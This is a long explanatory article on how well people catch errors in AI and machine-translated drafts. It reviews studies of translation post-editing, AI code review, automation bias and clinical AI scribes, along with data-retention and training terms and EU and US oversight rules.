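- highlights from XCOMET, a quality estimator trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights on words about which the translation model itself was uncertain, because their probability varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the model

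Three people per language worked under each condition, one each from the fast, average and slow editors in a trial task.

| Highlights | Inserted errors highlighted | Inserted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Consensus of earlier editors | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Trained estimator | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
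| Model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

The last two columns give the average per translator in the sample of 148 passages. The unedited drafts of these passages contained 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

All three kinds of highlight helped editors catch the inserted errors, but they did not consistently improve the final texts. Texts edited with consensus highlights had the fewest major errors in Italian and the most in Dutch, and the reverse was true for uncertainty highlights. Each figure comes from only three editors, so one careful or careless editor could account for much of the difference.

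No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues also had everyone edit a few more texts without highlights, and compared each person's speed on the two sets. Of the editors who had worked with highlights, two thirds were slower with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long. Two thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to three times. This may be because editors look up highlighted medical terms in a dictionary but can fix an awkward phrase in a post within seconds.

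### Why even human highlights helped only modestly

Sarti and colleagues included the consensus highlights as a best case, to show how much editors might gain if the software improved. But editors who saw these highlights corrected barely more of the inserted errors than those who saw automatic highlights.

One reason is that the earlier editors missed errors too. About a third of the inserted errors had no consensus highlight, meaning at least two of the three professionals had left each one alone. The consensus also included changes of taste, since two translators may both reword a sentence that was already correct.

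A highlight also shows editors where to look but not what is wrong. In one medical abstract, the researchers deleted the "no" from "No significant differences were found", which reversed the result. The uncertainty highlights marked this error in both languages, but only two of the six editors who saw them corrected it, compared with three of the six who had no highlights.

Most highlighted text needed no change. Even with consensus highlights, editors changed only 37% of the highlighted characters in Italian and 26% in Dutch, although these figures understate the highlights' accuracy because correcting a word's ending leaves the rest of it unchanged. Several translators called the highlights a distraction, and some ignored them and checked every sentence. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but editors with highlights corrected more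 of the errors inserted into the text. A translation company that went by its editors' opinions might therefore drop an aid that helped them correct more errors.

The uncertainty highlights' perfect score probably overstates how well they work. The researchers had replaced the model's own words with wrong ones, and a model is likely to be uncertain about words it would not have produced, but it may be quite confident about its own mistakes. These highlights are easy to produce, but they require access to the translation model's internals. Consensus highlights are useful in research but far too expensive for everyday use, because three people must edit the text beforehand.

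Other aids help the reader compare meanings. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Participants judged each translation alone and then again with one of four aids:

| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid |
|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 65% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69% |
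| Machine translation back into English | 72% |
| Questions answered from both the source and the back-translation | 77% |

Highlights were the only aid that did not significantly improve decisions, which is unsurprising when people can't read the highlighted words. The ranking may not apply to professional translators, who can read them. Still, answering a question such as "Did the groups differ?" once from the source and once from the draft might have exposed the missing "no" better than a highlight did.

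### Pairing people with software

An aid can also propose the correction. In *Automatic Correction of Human Translations*, Lin, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to correct human-written German translations. Nine professional translators then each reviewed 74 sentences of sportswear marketing, with the model's suggestions shown for a random half.

The reviewers accepted 79% of the suggestions. A tenth translator, who did no reviewing, ranked the sentences higher when the reviewer had seen a suggestion. With suggestions, reviewers typed less but saved no time. They spent more than twice as long per character on sentences where they rejected the suggestion as on those where they accepted it. Five said reliability was critical, and one explained that they had to read the whole sentence anyway in case the model had missed something.

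Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, compared 11 combinations of human and machine work. Expert raters marked the errors in each version, and serious errors added more to its score, so lower is better. These are seven of the combinations:

| First draft | Edited by | English to German | Chinese to English | Cost of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Nobody | 3.79 | 2.05 | 1 |
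| Person | One other person | 3.53 | 1.91 | 1.6 |
| Person | Two other people in turn | 3.70 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| Person | Language model | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Best machine | Nobody | 3.30 | 2.22 | 0 |
| Best machine | Person | 2.98 | 1.87 | 0.6 |
| Best machine | Language model | 3.36 | 1.94 | 0 |

Human editors improved machine drafts more than the language model did, but the model did at least as well as they did on human drafts. In German, human editors changed 68% of the passages in the best machine draft and 35% of those in the human translation, even though the human translation had the worse score. Liu and colleagues suggest that people notice a machine's unfamiliar mistakes more easily than errors they might make themselves.

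When Liu and colleagues added a second human editor, the cost rose from 1.6 to 2.2 times that of a plain human translation, with no significant gain in either language. They tested this only on human drafts, so a second editor might improve machine drafts more. The costs are assumed from the industry's rule of thumb that editing costs about 60% as much as translating, and they exclude the cost of running the models.

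Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 for the best German draft and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the editor, and current models may make different errors. A reviewer adds most when they tend to miss different things from whoever wrote or checked the text before, and this principle may last longer than the scores.

### AI reviewers of code

An AI reviewer reads a proposed code change and comments on it, usually before or alongside a human reviewer.

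In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. In some reviews, developers worked alone. In others, they started from a review by GPT-4, or from a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers passed off as AI-generated.

Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review also found 50%, although that review already listed 42% on average. If the developers had searched as well as usual and their misses had been unrelated to GPT-4's, the two together would have found about 71%. Problems that are easy for GPT-4 are probably easy for people too, which would lower that figure, but the developers also seem to have searched less. They commented mostly on lines GPT-4 had flagged and kept 89% of the issues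 it raised. The extra issues in their reviews were mostly minor.

With the perfect review, developers typically reported all the planted problems, so a strong enough AI reviewer can raise the catch rate even if people add nothing to its findings. But the review saved developers no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

GPT-4 is far behind today's models, but even a better model can't check code against a rule it has no information about. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on the model and on whether the code gave any clue to the rule it broke. One program looked sensible but scheduled aircraft maintenance only when flight hours and flight cycles had both reached their limits, when either should have been enough. A reviewer who hasn't seen a shop's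 30-day returns policy has the same problem, and the simplest aid may be to give the reviewer, human or AI, the policy in writing.

Records from real projects show how people respond to AI reviewers, but not how many errors the reviewers catch. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. At least 85% of the conversations started by an AI agent ended with its first comment. Many of the ignored suggestions may have been trivial, but developers can also ignore a bot more easily than a colleague.

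*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of agents' pull requests when only AI had reviewed them, compared with 68% when only people had. The paper attributes the lower rate to noisy AI comments. But people may not have reviewed changes they didn't intend to merge, in which case the AI's comments made little difference.

AI review also may not relieve overloaded teams. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). AI review may save little work, or the busiest teams may use it most.

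### The danger of unmarked errors

An aid can make editors worse at finding the errors it misses if they come to treat unmarked text as safe. The best evidence comes from breast scans on which software marks suspicious areas. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers when the mark was correct, but missed many when the mark was misplaced or absent. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe the same pattern as over-reliance, which also leads to more false alarms when the software fails.

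When participants could choose whether to use the marks, they raised fewer false alarms than participants who saw them automatically (17% against 30%), but they missed more cancers (32% against 26%). A hospital would have to weigh the extra cancers found with automatic marks against the extra healthy women called back.

Sarti and colleagues' results on individual errors give only a rough check on whether translators behave the same way. For the six inserted errors that the trained estimator highlighted in both languages, editors without highlights made the correction 61% of the time, and editors with the estimator's highlights 78%. For the three it highlighted in neither language, the rates were 39% and 36%. So the highlights helped where they appeared and made little difference elsewhere, but three errors are far too few to rule out the danger. One of the three was an addition to the text,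 which all six editors without highlights corrected but only three of the six with the estimator's highlights did.

### Judging before seeing the draft

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a problem through before they can accept a machine's answer. For example, a doctor might have to write down a diagnosis before seeing the computer's.

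Cognitive forcing measures, which prompt people to think before accepting an AI's answer, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, according to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026). But the same summary cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish firm mostly preferred to see the AI's review upfront.

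It is also unclear whether the order of the AI's and the person's opinions matters much for accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians made diagnoses with an AI system that gave either the first or the second opinion. They scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI went first and 6.8 points higher when it went second, but the difference between the two orders could be due to chance. These averages don't show which order protected patients better when the AI was wrong.

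The main drawback is time, since a translator who has to translate a sentence before seeing the draft gains almost nothing from having one. For replies to patients, a lighter version would have the doctor read the message and note how urgent it is before the draft appears. That would take seconds and targets the kind of error that most doctors in Biro's experiment missed, but it would need testing.

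### Warnings, time and pay

Warnings are easy to add, and some of them work. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered difficult questions with a language model's help. On law school admission questions, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice without taking significantly more time. Highlighting uncertain words in the model's answers made people rely less on wrong answers, but it slowed them down and did not improve their judgment overall. A specific warning may also help people catch errors that the computer leaves unmarked. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about the drawbacks of the computer's marks on breast scans reduced their over-reliance on the marks while keeping the benefits.

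A warning can also make people slower without making them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eyes moved across it in much the same way as across unlabelled code, which suggests that they did not inspect it in finer detail. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers found.

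Giving editors more time may not help them catch more errors unless they use it to check something new. Sarti and colleagues found no clear link between a translator's speed and how much they improved the text. But these translators chose their own pace, and the fast ones may have been more skilled, so the finding doesn't show that a company can safely cut the time it allows.

Pay affects how much time editors choose to spend on a text. An editor paid by the word who takes two hours over a text instead of one earns half as much per hour, even if the extra hour catches a dangerous error. One translator in Sarti's experiment complained that post-editing was often poorly paid, and another said that using it to cut costs lowered quality. None of the experiments described here tested a higher rate per word. The closest was Beck's, in which a small bonus made no clear difference.

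Paying for much more time would also remove the financial reason for post-editing. Liu and colleagues assume that editing a machine draft costs 0.6 times as much as translating from scratch. Paying editors for twice the time would raise that to 1.2 times. An agency could afford this for a drug label or a contract, but hardly for every text.

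## Who keeps the edits, and who may train on them?

The company that makes the editing software, or the employer that pays for it, usually keeps the edits, if anyone does. The model's developer often never receives the corrected text. By default, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft don't train their main models on business customers' prompts or the replies to them. Individual programmers are the main exception, because GitHub trains on their edits unless they opt out.

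### Four conditions for an edit to become training data

For an edit to be fully usable as training data:

- the person has to make the correction in a tool that logs it
- someone has to keep the draft together with the final version
- someone has to be able to find out why the person made the change
- whoever can retrain the model needs the right to use both texts

If the support worker had copied the draft into an ordinary email program before changing the refund period from 14 days to 30, the drafting software would have recorded only that the draft was copied. If only the sent reply survives, nobody can tell that the model wrote 14. If both versions survive but the reason for the change doesn't, a developer can't tell whether the model ignored the refund policy or never received it. Even if the shop has the whole record, its contract may stop the model's developer from training on it.

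How much each condition matters depends on the purpose. A company that only wants more examples of good translations can train on the source and the final text without the draft. It would also need the draft if it wanted to see what the model got wrong or train the model to prefer the edited version. The reason for an edit matters most when the editor knew something the model didn't. A model trained on the corrected refund reply might learn to promise every shop's customers 30 days instead of looking up each shop's policy.

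### Translation

A translation memory lets translators reuse an old translation when a similar sentence comes up. It usually stores each source sentence with its approved translation, a date and a user name, but not the machine's draft. Without the drafts, even a large memory of post-edited sentences has no direct record of the machine's mistakes. A company could recreate the drafts by running the source sentences through the machine again, but only if it still has the same version of the system. Online translation services change over time, so the new draft may differ from the one the translator corrected.

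Adaptive translation systems use the finished pairs immediately. ModernMT looks for similar sentences in the memory and adjusts its translation to match them. Lilt's system updates each time the translator confirms a sentence. If a translator corrects a technical term on page 2 of a manual, the draft of page 40 may already contain the right one. But the system can also pick up the translator's mistakes and personal preferences. Minder and colleagues found that many edits change text that was already correct, and an adaptive system has no reliable way to distinguish these from real corrections.

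Translated, the company behind ModernMT, has one of the longest records of post-editing. Its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers using the company's software, Matecat. Translated divides the time a translator spends on a segment by the number of words in it. The Next Web (2023) reported that the average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds.

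The average leaves out a lot of work. The company Translated removed unedited sentences, sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, and large customers' jobs, and kept only six languages for which machine translation works well. As the drafts improve, more sentences need no edits and drop out of the sample, so the average doesn't show how much time translators save on them. It also doesn't show how often translators approve a draft or what they correct.

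Editing time can fall because the drafts are better or because translators check them less carefully. Translated says the quality of its finished translations has barely changed, which suggests that less careful checking is not the main cause. It counted about 50 errors per thousand words in machine translations, about 10 after one professional had reviewed them, and 5 after a second. The first review cut errors by a net 80%, close to the 85% that Comparin and Mendes found at Unbabel.

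Translated also forecasts that once drafts contain only 10 errors per thousand words, the same two reviews will reduce them to 2. That would be an 80% reduction, compared with 90% for the drafts of the time. The company does not explain the difference, but its forecast implies that reviewers will remove a smaller share of the errors in better drafts.

Other platforms log editing on a large scale. Phrase's *98*, an analysis of about 957 million data points from its translation software, found that editing a machine-translated segment took 5.8 seconds on average. Translation companies have the means to meet the first condition, but a log of editing times can't replace the edit pairs.

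### Programming

Programmers store more versions of their work than translators or support workers do, and their commit messages may explain the changes. But an ordinary commit doesn't record which lines an AI wrote, and corrections made before a commit are lost unless the code editor logged them. The companies that make AI coding tools are therefore best placed to collect the edits.

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced on 25 March that from 24 April GitHub would train on data from Copilot's individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless users opted out. This data may include outputs that users accepted or modified, as well as the code around the cursor, comments, file names and ratings of suggestions. Users who had already opted out of data collection for product improvements did not have to do so again.

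GitHub doesn't train on the contents of a private repository that is only being stored. But when someone uses Copilot in that repository, the tool processes some of the code, and GitHub may train on that part. GitHub may share the data with affiliated companies, including its owner, Microsoft, but not with outside model developers.

The program excludes Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans and any repository an enterprise owns. GitHub therefore probably learns more from students, hobbyists and freelancers than from large software teams, where a colleague may have caught errors the original programmer missed. GitHub reports, as evidence that the data helps, that programmers accepted more suggestions after it trained models on data from Microsoft employees. But programmers often correct code after accepting it, so this isn't evidence that the suggestions contained fewer errors.

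The person who controls the opt-out may not own the code. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires staff to use Copilot on the university's code through licences that the university manages, unless they turn off training on a personal plan and get written approval first. A small client whose freelancer uses a personal plan may have no such rule and may not know that its code could be used for training.

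When a setting called Privacy Mode is on, neither Cursor nor the developers of the models it uses may train on a user's code. Cursor's *Privacy and data* says that the setting is on by default for teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off. When it is off, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and "editor actions", which could include the corrections a programmer makes to a suggestion.

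These terms date from shortly before SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. Smith (2026) reported the change on 2 December in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. SpaceX's AI business had already used that name for another coding tool. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a security researcher found the earlier tool uploaded much more of customers' code than it needed. The company promised to delete all the user data it had received up to then. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said its early beta had retained data by default, except for customers with a no-retention agreement, and that it had since changed the default.

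The researcher's report covered uploads in general and does not establish that the company trained on anyone's corrections. But it shows why a buyer should check what a tool sends as well as what the contract allows.

### Office and support software

A company that supplies a language model usually sees the draft but not the correction. If someone asks ChatGPT for an email, copies the answer into Outlook and edits it there, OpenAI doesn't receive the edited version. Nor does it receive the edits when a support platform requests a draft from OpenAI and displays it in the platform's own reply box. Even if the contract allowed OpenAI to train on those edits, the platform would have to send them back.

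By default, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft don't train their generative models on business customers' data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* rules out training on data from its business products and API unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training on customers' inputs and outputs, although its *Data policies* for Claude Code allow customers to opt in. Google needs the customer's permission to train generative models on Workspace data. Microsoft doesn't use prompts or responses from Microsoft 365 Copilot to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products.

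| Supplier | Does it train generative models on business customers' prompts and outputs? | What else it may do with their data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not by default | Store it, for a period that enterprise customers control |
| Anthropic | No, unless the customer opts in | Use feedback that the customer chooses to give |
| Google Workspace | Not without permission | Use feedback to track satisfaction and fix bugs |
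| Microsoft 365 Copilot | No | Log prompts and responses in Copilot Chat |

Google makes an exception for some simple edits. When people accept or reject a spelling suggestion, it may use the anonymised or aggregated results to improve features such as spell check and autocomplete, according to its *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. Such an edit is easier to share than a corrected email because it can be useful without the rest of the message.

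The customer is in a better position to use the edits, but it may have to combine separate records to do so. In Google Workspace, for example, an administrator can decide how long to keep prompts and drafts, while the final email or document follows separate retention rules. A company that wants to pair drafts with their final versions therefore has to do so before either is deleted.

Owning the texts may not be enough to train on them. OpenAI says business customers own their inputs and outputs, and Anthropic assigns its rights in Claude's outputs to the customer. But Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its services to train competing models. A hospital could store Claude's drafts with its doctors' corrections and study the errors. If it wanted to train its own drafting model on those pairs, its lawyers would have to decide whether that model competes with Claude, without a definition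 of "competing" in the clause.

Support and sales platforms can log the whole process because people edit inside them. *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) gives an example from Salesforce in which a model drafts a sales email and the salesperson accepts it, edits it or asks for another. Salesforce stores the prompt, the model's response, the salesperson's action and any specific changes to the email.

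A Salesforce application can translate a model's response or split it into several parts before showing it to the user. If the translation introduces an error and the user corrects it, comparing the model's original response with the final email would make the error look like the model's. Salesforce stores the altered version separately, so an analyst can compare the final email with the text the user saw.

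Users can also explain what was wrong. Salesforce's *Access Models API with Apex* describes a free-text feedback field, which the system cuts to 1,024 characters when storing it. That is enough for a note like "refund period is 30 days, see policy", but few people will type even a note that short while customers are waiting.

On other platforms, the log may be less complete or switched off. In Microsoft's customer service software, an administrator has to tick a box before the system stores support workers' actions, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Copilot responses in Dynamics 365 Customer Service* (2024). The stored actions include using a suggested reply, but that record doesn't necessarily show whether the worker changed the reply before sending it. Copilot works just as well with the box unticked, so a manager may not notice that the history is missing until someone wants to analyse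 it.

Zendesk trains some of its own models on customers' data after removing identifying details, but these models produce labels rather than text. Its documentation says that its text-writing features use OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI won't train on the inputs. Under that arrangement, a correction to a drafted reply doesn't improve the OpenAI model that wrote it. Other companies, including Airbnb in customer service and Abridge in medical notes, do keep edits to improve the models that write their drafts.

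### What workers know, own and earn

The "customer" in these business contracts is the employer. An individual Copilot user had 30 days between GitHub's announcement and the start of training, and can still opt out. An employee on a company account usually has no such choice, because an administrator decides what to log and how long to keep it. Microsoft says, for instance, that IT administrators can search employees' prompts and the responses in its Copilot Chat for work. A promise not to train on a company's data therefore does little for employees who are mainly worried about what their employer will do with it.

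A record of edits also contains information about the person who made them. According to Microsoft's *Download Copilot transcript data*, the customer service software stores each worker's interactions with Copilot under a unique ID. Keystroke logs are more intrusive because they also show pauses, false starts and typing speed. Sarti and colleagues needed this detail for a study, but an agency that only wants to know what its translation system gets wrong needs just the draft and the final text.

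Workers have good reason to object if the same record determines who gets work. Translated chooses among more than 500,000 freelancers with a ranking system that considers over 30 factors, including quality and punctuality. The factors it names don't include editing speed, but an agency that ranked people by speed would penalise a translator who spent five minutes checking a drug dose that turned out to be right. Removing names from the log would prevent this, but then the agency couldn't see which editors miss the most errors and need help.

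Translators rarely keep control of the finished text either. Copyright law generally protects a translation as a work in its own right, but freelancers' contracts often transfer the rights to the agency or client. Employers usually own what their staff write at work. A single correction, such as changing 14 to 30, is probably too small for copyright to protect. Someone who corrects thousands of drafts may therefore create valuable training data but have no right to stop others from using it or to share in the proceeds.

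Translated says it pays freelancers both for the words they translate and for those the machine processes, and that this has raised their compensation by 25% on average. It doesn't say whether the increase is in pay per word, per hour or per year. The payment is for doing the work, whereas a licence fee would continue for as long as a model used the corrections.

How a company pays translators can affect the edits it collects. Some translation companies measure effort by edit distance. If they also base pay on it, a translator who spends ten minutes checking a difficult paragraph and changes one number earns less than one who rewords it freely. Translators then have a financial reason to make optional changes, and a model trained on those changes may learn preferences that nobody would have insisted on.

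### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or to decide who gets credit. Ordinary translation, customer service and programming tools are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

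| Rule | Main requirement | Does it require anyone to keep corrections? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system and to disregard or override its output | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use the system must assign competent overseers and keep the logs they control for at least six months | Only if the logs contain them |
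| US health rule, 45 CFR 92.201 | A qualified human translator must review critical machine translations | No |

A log can satisfy Article 12 without showing what a person did with the output. Suppose a high-risk system drafts an assessment of a job applicant, and a recruiter copies it into a word processor and reverses the conclusion. The recruiter has overridden the system, as Article 14 is meant to allow. But the system's log may contain only the original draft, and nothing in these articles expressly requires the employer to add the recruiter's version.

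The Act's high-risk list includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks based on their behaviour. A tool that ranked translators by how they edit could therefore fall under the Act even though the translation system did not. Article 26 would then require an employer to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the tool. EU data protection law already requires employers to tell workers what personal data they collect and why, including keystroke logs tied to a named person.

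The US rule covers healthcare providers and insurers that receive federal funding. It applies when a text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A discharge letter with drug doses would qualify. But the hospital doesn't have to keep the machine's draft, count the reviewer's changes or find out how many errors the reviewer misses.

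### Should the law require evidence that the check works?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) criticises laws that require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. Green argues that such laws give a false sense of security and let government agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility, because a person has officially checked the result. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show with empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the agency's case before it could use the system.

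Walter (2023) similarly criticized the draft AI Act, arguing that human monitors should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Walter also wrote that the draft ignored human error in supervision. That goes too far, since Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias. But the article asks only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it.

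Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites drivers who took over from autonomous cars in time, child welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice, and users who spotted a chatbot's false statements. It still concludes that the Act should require tests, because oversight fails in many other settings. The successful cases don't really satisfy Green, who wants evidence for each use.

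A stronger reply is that an imperfect check can still be better than none. The doctors in Biro's experiment corrected only about a third of the faulty drafts, but without them every faulty draft would have reached a patient. If a hospital is going to use the drafts anyway, it would be foolish to drop the review while waiting for better evidence. Green's objection is much stronger if the hospital adopted the drafts only because it believed doctors would catch the errors. In that case, the review helped put patients at risk from the errors they missed.

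Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, proposes judging the competence and independence of the oversight system as a whole, instead of checking every decision before it takes effect, and giving people a quick way to contest a decision and have it corrected. This could work for a wrong refund date, since the shop can apologise and pay compensation. It would be a poor substitute for review when a reply to a patient misses a blood clot, because the patient may not know anything is wrong until it is too late.

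*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that human review is becoming the default safeguard for government use of AI in the United States. Legislators could keep requiring human review and add a test of the reviewers. For example, they could require a hospital that uses machine translation to insert errors, such as a changed dose in a discharge letter, and measure how many its reviewers catch.

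## What can edit records tell about a system's errors?

Edit records show which parts of a system's drafts people change, and can reveal patterns such as regular overconfidence. They don't include the errors people miss, so they can't be used alone to count them. If editors start changing fewer drafts, the system may have improved or the editors may have stopped reading closely, and the edit rate alone may not show which.

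### Two explanations for one edit rate

Suppose a company's support workers handle 1,000 AI drafts a month. At first 100 of the drafts are wrong, with one error each. The workers correct 60 of these and send the other 40 as they are. They also restyle 270 of the 900 sound drafts, so they edit 330 drafts in all, an edit rate of 33%. A year later the edit rate has fallen to 16%, which could have happened in either of these ways:

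| | At first | Later, if drafts improved | Later, if editors tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 60 | 12 | 25 |
| Sound drafts restyled | 270 | 147 | 135 |
| Edit rate | 33% | 16% | 16% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Errors sent | 40 | 8 | 75 |

If the drafts improved, customers receive a fifth as many errors as before. If the editors tired, customers receive nearly twice as many.

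The edit rate mixes three quantities:

edit rate = p × c + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the catch rate and r is the share of correct drafts that the workers restyle. One number isn't enough to determine all three. If the company separated corrections from restyling, it would see 12 corrections in one case and 25 in the other, both far below the original 60, but it still wouldn't know how many errors the workers had missed.

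An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) studied 1,868 physicians in an American hospital network that introduced a scribe made by Abridge. The physicians left roughly 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged, and this share rose as they gained experience. Aslim and colleagues interpret this as efficiency, because physicians may have learned to run consultations in a way that suits the scribe.

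That may well be right. Physicians' measured output rose by about 20%, so the scribe probably saved them time. But physicians who had stopped reading the notes closely would also have left more text unchanged. Physicians rated the notes slightly higher as they gained experience, but someone who overlooks an error has no reason to rate the note lower. The acceptance figure also excludes discarded notes, and physicians kept the AI's note in only 29% of sessions.

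*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a controlled trial, raises the same problem. The average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after physicians began using AI, and the paper interprets this as a sign that AI had not harmed the documentation. The difference from the control group was not statistically significant, and even a clear fall could have meant that people were leaving more errors uncorrected.

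### What clinicians change in AI-written notes

Edit records are better at showing what kinds of content people change. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the edits into 713 passages and labelled every change in each passage, so a passage could have several labels.

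| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians changed medical content much more often than style. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. This looks like a clear error by the system, but Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. In another note, the diagnosis changed from a muscle disease to a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. The draft may have accurately recorded what the doctor thought before the result came back. The sample left out notes that clinicians signed unchanged, where any errors would have gone straight into the patient's record.

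A change is more likely to reflect the system, rather than a personal habit, if many clinicians make it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they more often added hedging than removed it. A typical edit changes "due to" to "likely due to". The amount of hedging they added also differed between vendors, which suggests that some systems' drafts are worded more confidently than others'.

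Clinicians may hedge to protect themselves. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews in which clinicians gave four main aims for their edits: accuracy, detail specific to their specialty, coding and legal standards, and a professional, readable note. One said they had prescribed a drug for an overactive bladder, but the AI draft made it look like an inappropriate treatment for recurrent infections. Someone who saw only the edit might not realise that it corrected the reason for the prescription.

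A plausible explanation for the edits can also be mostly wrong, as with the idea that clinicians mainly replace patients' everyday language in scribes' drafts with medical terms. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such replacements, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", in 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections and found them in only 5.8%. Clinicians cut the number of everyday terms by 28% and the number of medical terms by 29%, so they seem mostly to have been shortening the drafts.

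Cho and colleagues also compared 207 clinicians who had contributed more than ten sections each. Most edited moderately, 28 made very heavy changes, and four made no changes to any section. Those four may have had simple cases, or they may not have been reading their notes. The edits don't show which, but a hospital could use them to decide whose notes to check first.

#### Keeping the conversation as well as the draft

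Edits are easier to interpret alongside the conversation behind the draft. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, compared the transcript, the AI draft and the final note for 248 visits to a Melbourne hospital. Doctors made 872 additions and 271 deletions. In 83% of the additions, the scribe had left out information that was in the transcript. The other 17% were details it could not have got from the transcript.

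Ungrounded edits are those based on information the model never received. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, estimate that more than 45% of edited notes from one AI scribe contain at least one. A hospital that counted all of these edits as the scribe's errors would hold it responsible for information it had no access to.

The Melbourne figures also show that the share of text clinicians keep can understate how much work the drafts needed. Doctors deleted only 2,274 of the 44,589 words in the drafts, so they kept about 95%, but they also added 18,140 words, or 41 for every 100 that the AI had written.

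*KnowBench* (Kang and Zhang, 2026) uses the share of text that clinicians keep to measure how much work an AI scribe saves them. Kang and Zhang work for Knowtex, which sells AI scribes, and report that clinicians kept 97.99% of the text in more than a million signed notes. Text that clinicians add doesn't lower this figure. Kang and Zhang propose a separate measure of completeness but have not published its results.

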